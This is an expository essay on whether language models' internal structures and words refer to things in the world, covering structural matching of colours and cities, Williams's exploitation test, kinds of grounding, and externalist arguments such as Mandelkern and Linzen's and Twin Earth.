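The mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to this kind of argument in 1928, when he criticised Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. He argued that any set of things with enough members can be given any structure. Suppose a model places "red" closer to "orange" than to "green". We can pair each word with a pebble and define the distance between two pebbles as the distance between their words. The pebbles then have the same structure as the words, so it is true but uninformative to say that some relation among the pebbles matches the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Newman when they warn that matching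 structures are too easy to find, as does Williams.

One remedy is to allow only relations that matter independently of the model, such as how alike two colours look. This excludes the pebbles, but it doesn't always determine which word goes with which colour. For example, the pure colours red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta can be arranged in a circle in that order. In RGB codes, neighbours are 255 apart, colours two steps apart are 361 apart, and opposite colours are 442 apart. If every word moves one place round the circle, so that "red" stands for yellow and "yellow" for green, all the distances stay the same.

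Six words can be paired with six colours in 720 ways. Twelve of these preserve every distance between the colours: six rotations, including the one that leaves everything in place, and their six mirror images. Structure therefore rules out 708 pairings but leaves 12 possible. Pointing to red and saying "red" reduces the 12 to two, and naming a second colour leaves only one, unless that colour is cyan, the opposite of red. Patel and Pavlick's experiment with rotated colours is consistent with this. GPT-3 named colours about as well after the rotation as before, so its knowledge of how colours relate was compatible with either pairing, and the examples in the prompt determined which one applied.

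Colours as people see them are less regular. The standard formulas give these distances in CIELAB:

| Neighbours | RGB distance | CIELAB distance |
|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 255 | 114 |
| Yellow and green | 255 | 66 |
| Green and cyan | 255 | 105 |
| Cyan and blue | 255 | 169 |
| Blue and magenta | 255 | 58 |
| Magenta and red | 255 | 129 |

Moving every word one place would now match a gap of 114 with a gap of 66. None of the other 11 pairings preserves all the distances either, so a model that reproduced the distances exactly would fit the colours in only one way.

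An approximate match is much less decisive. One of the mirror images swaps red with cyan, yellow with green, and blue with magenta. The swap changes the distance between neighbouring colours by at most about 40, and the 15 distances among the six colours correlate at 0.82 with the same distances after the swap. A model could therefore score above 0.8 even with red and cyan swapped. Using more colours helps, but precision still matters. In Kawakita and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated fairly well with people's, but aligning the two sets of ratings paired few colours correctly.

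Even if the model's structure matched the colours perfectly, the structure alone would not make "red" stand for a colour rather than for some other object with the same relations. CIELAB has three dimensions, so someone could hang six beads in a room at the colours' coordinates, one centimetre per unit. The distances between the beads would match the model's structure exactly as well as the colours do, and distance in a room is hardly an artificial relation.

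Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related point about the agreement between text-only and vision models. Two models can arrange their inputs in the same way, but this doesn't determine what either arrangement is about. Landau and Keren draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that dogs usually cause a certain state in an animal's brain, and that horses seen in poor light sometimes cause it too. Correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs, in which case it is a mistake when a horse causes it, or "dogs, or horses in poor light", in which case neither response is a mistake.

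### Using the match to succeed

Williams argues that a matching structure represents something only if the system *exploits* the match, so that the match helps explain the system's success at a task. First, the system's processing must respond to the internal relations that form the match. The neurons in a brain may differ slightly in colour, and their colours might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the match must contribute to success. Distances between states of a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't help the frog catch flies. The condition also excludes the beads, whose positions make no difference to how well a model answers questions about colour.

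Word statistics are harder to rule out. A model's arrangement of cities may match both their positions on the globe and how often their names occur together. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to fit first one pattern more closely, then the other, and comparing the effects on performance to find out which match the model uses. The test requires cases where the patterns differ, such as "Washington", which often appears with the names of distant capitals. Researchers could shift its activation to fit the true distances in one run and the word associations in another, using changes of equal size. If only the first shift improved performance, that would be evidence that the model uses the match with geography.

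The standard for better performance depends on how developers trained the model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. "Warsaw" would be a false answer to a question about the capital, but still a good prediction of what people write. Williams therefore judges a model trained only to predict text by how probable its output is in human writing. Even such a model might use an accurate map to make its predictions.

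Many developers also train their models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters often reward truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives a model the function of producing true statements, so that a false one fails to represent the world correctly and is not just unlikely text. Williams agrees that such training changes what counts as success. But raters can reward only what they believe is true, so those who hadn't heard about Kraków would still prefer "Warsaw".

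Existing experiments meet the condition only in part. Williams describes one by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on text-only models, in which adding the same list of numbers to different activations turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing". This suggests that processing responds to relations between activations, although the change had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because they moved cities towards or away from their true positions in the models' representations. Williams objects to treating it as proof because Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text, and didn't test whether a closer fit to word statistics would have had a larger effect.

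Yetman considers it too strict to tie representation to success. A traveller who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round reliably gets lost, but still has a map. An intervention could accommodate this objection by testing whether changing a model's layout changes its mistakes in the way the new layout predicts. If it does, the model is using the layout, even if badly.

### Words with a history

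Coelho Mollo and Millière trace some of the confusion in this debate to the word "grounding", which researchers use in five senses:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "banana" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Bananas |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, tastes and movements, such as peeling |
| Relational | Other words, such as "fruit" and "ripe" |
| Communicative | An interpretation that two speakers agree on |
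| Epistemic | Entries in a store of facts |

Only referential grounding connects representations to things in the world. Other kinds of grounding connect representations to one another, which leaves open how any of them comes to be about a thing such as a banana. This is also true of grounding in images. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does, and a model trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The model would have rich sensorimotor grounding, but like a language model it would only be predicting data that people had generated. They conclude that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

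Philosophers known as externalists explain reference by a word's history. In Saul Kripke's theory, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes, people first use a name for a particular thing, and speakers then pass the name on to others. Later speakers can use it to refer to that thing even if their beliefs about it are wrong.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to models using the example of a student called Luke. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone. The difference can't come from what Luke knows, because his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Mandelkern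 and Linzen argue that it comes from Luke belonging to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence also received a word with that history. By the same reasoning, a model that puts a village in the wrong valley could still be making a mistake about that village.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, because that depends on whether a model counts as a member of the linguistic community. Membership may require an intention, perhaps only implicit, to use a word as others use it. They leave open whether models can have such intentions, but note that we don't require children to reflect much on language. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) is more cautious, and suggests that an inherited causal link to human language may not be enough.

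To make their view more intuitive, Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" or to discuss Peano, most people would presumably accept that his words refer. But they may accept this because Izzy is a person who wants to get out, in which case they would have no similar reason to accept it of a model that had read the same text.

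*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that people's use of words for real things leaves patterns in language, and that training turns these patterns into stable numerical relations inside a model. This would explain why a model's internal map resembles the Earth, but the resemblance would still not determine which places the model's words refer to.

### Particular things and the look of red

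The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet discovers the difference, people on both call their liquid "water". Mandelkern and Linzen accept Putnam's conclusion that the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to the other liquid on Twin Earth. Now suppose the two planets produced exactly the same texts, and someone trained a model on each planet in exactly the same way. Every activation in the two models would be identical. If externalists are right, the models' words could still refer to different liquids, and no probe or intervention would reveal it. Likewise, "Oslo" could refer to the city on Earth in one model and to its duplicate on Twin Earth in the other.

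A person blind from birth could memorise all 15 CIELAB distances among the six colours and work out that red is more like magenta than like green. Piantadosi and Hill would count this knowledge as part of what "red" means. Harnad thinks meaning also includes feeling, and this person would still not know what it is like to see red. He thinks language models don't know either, because they feel nothing. He also argues that we would be unable to explain how or why a robot felt anything, even if it could see and act exactly as people do.
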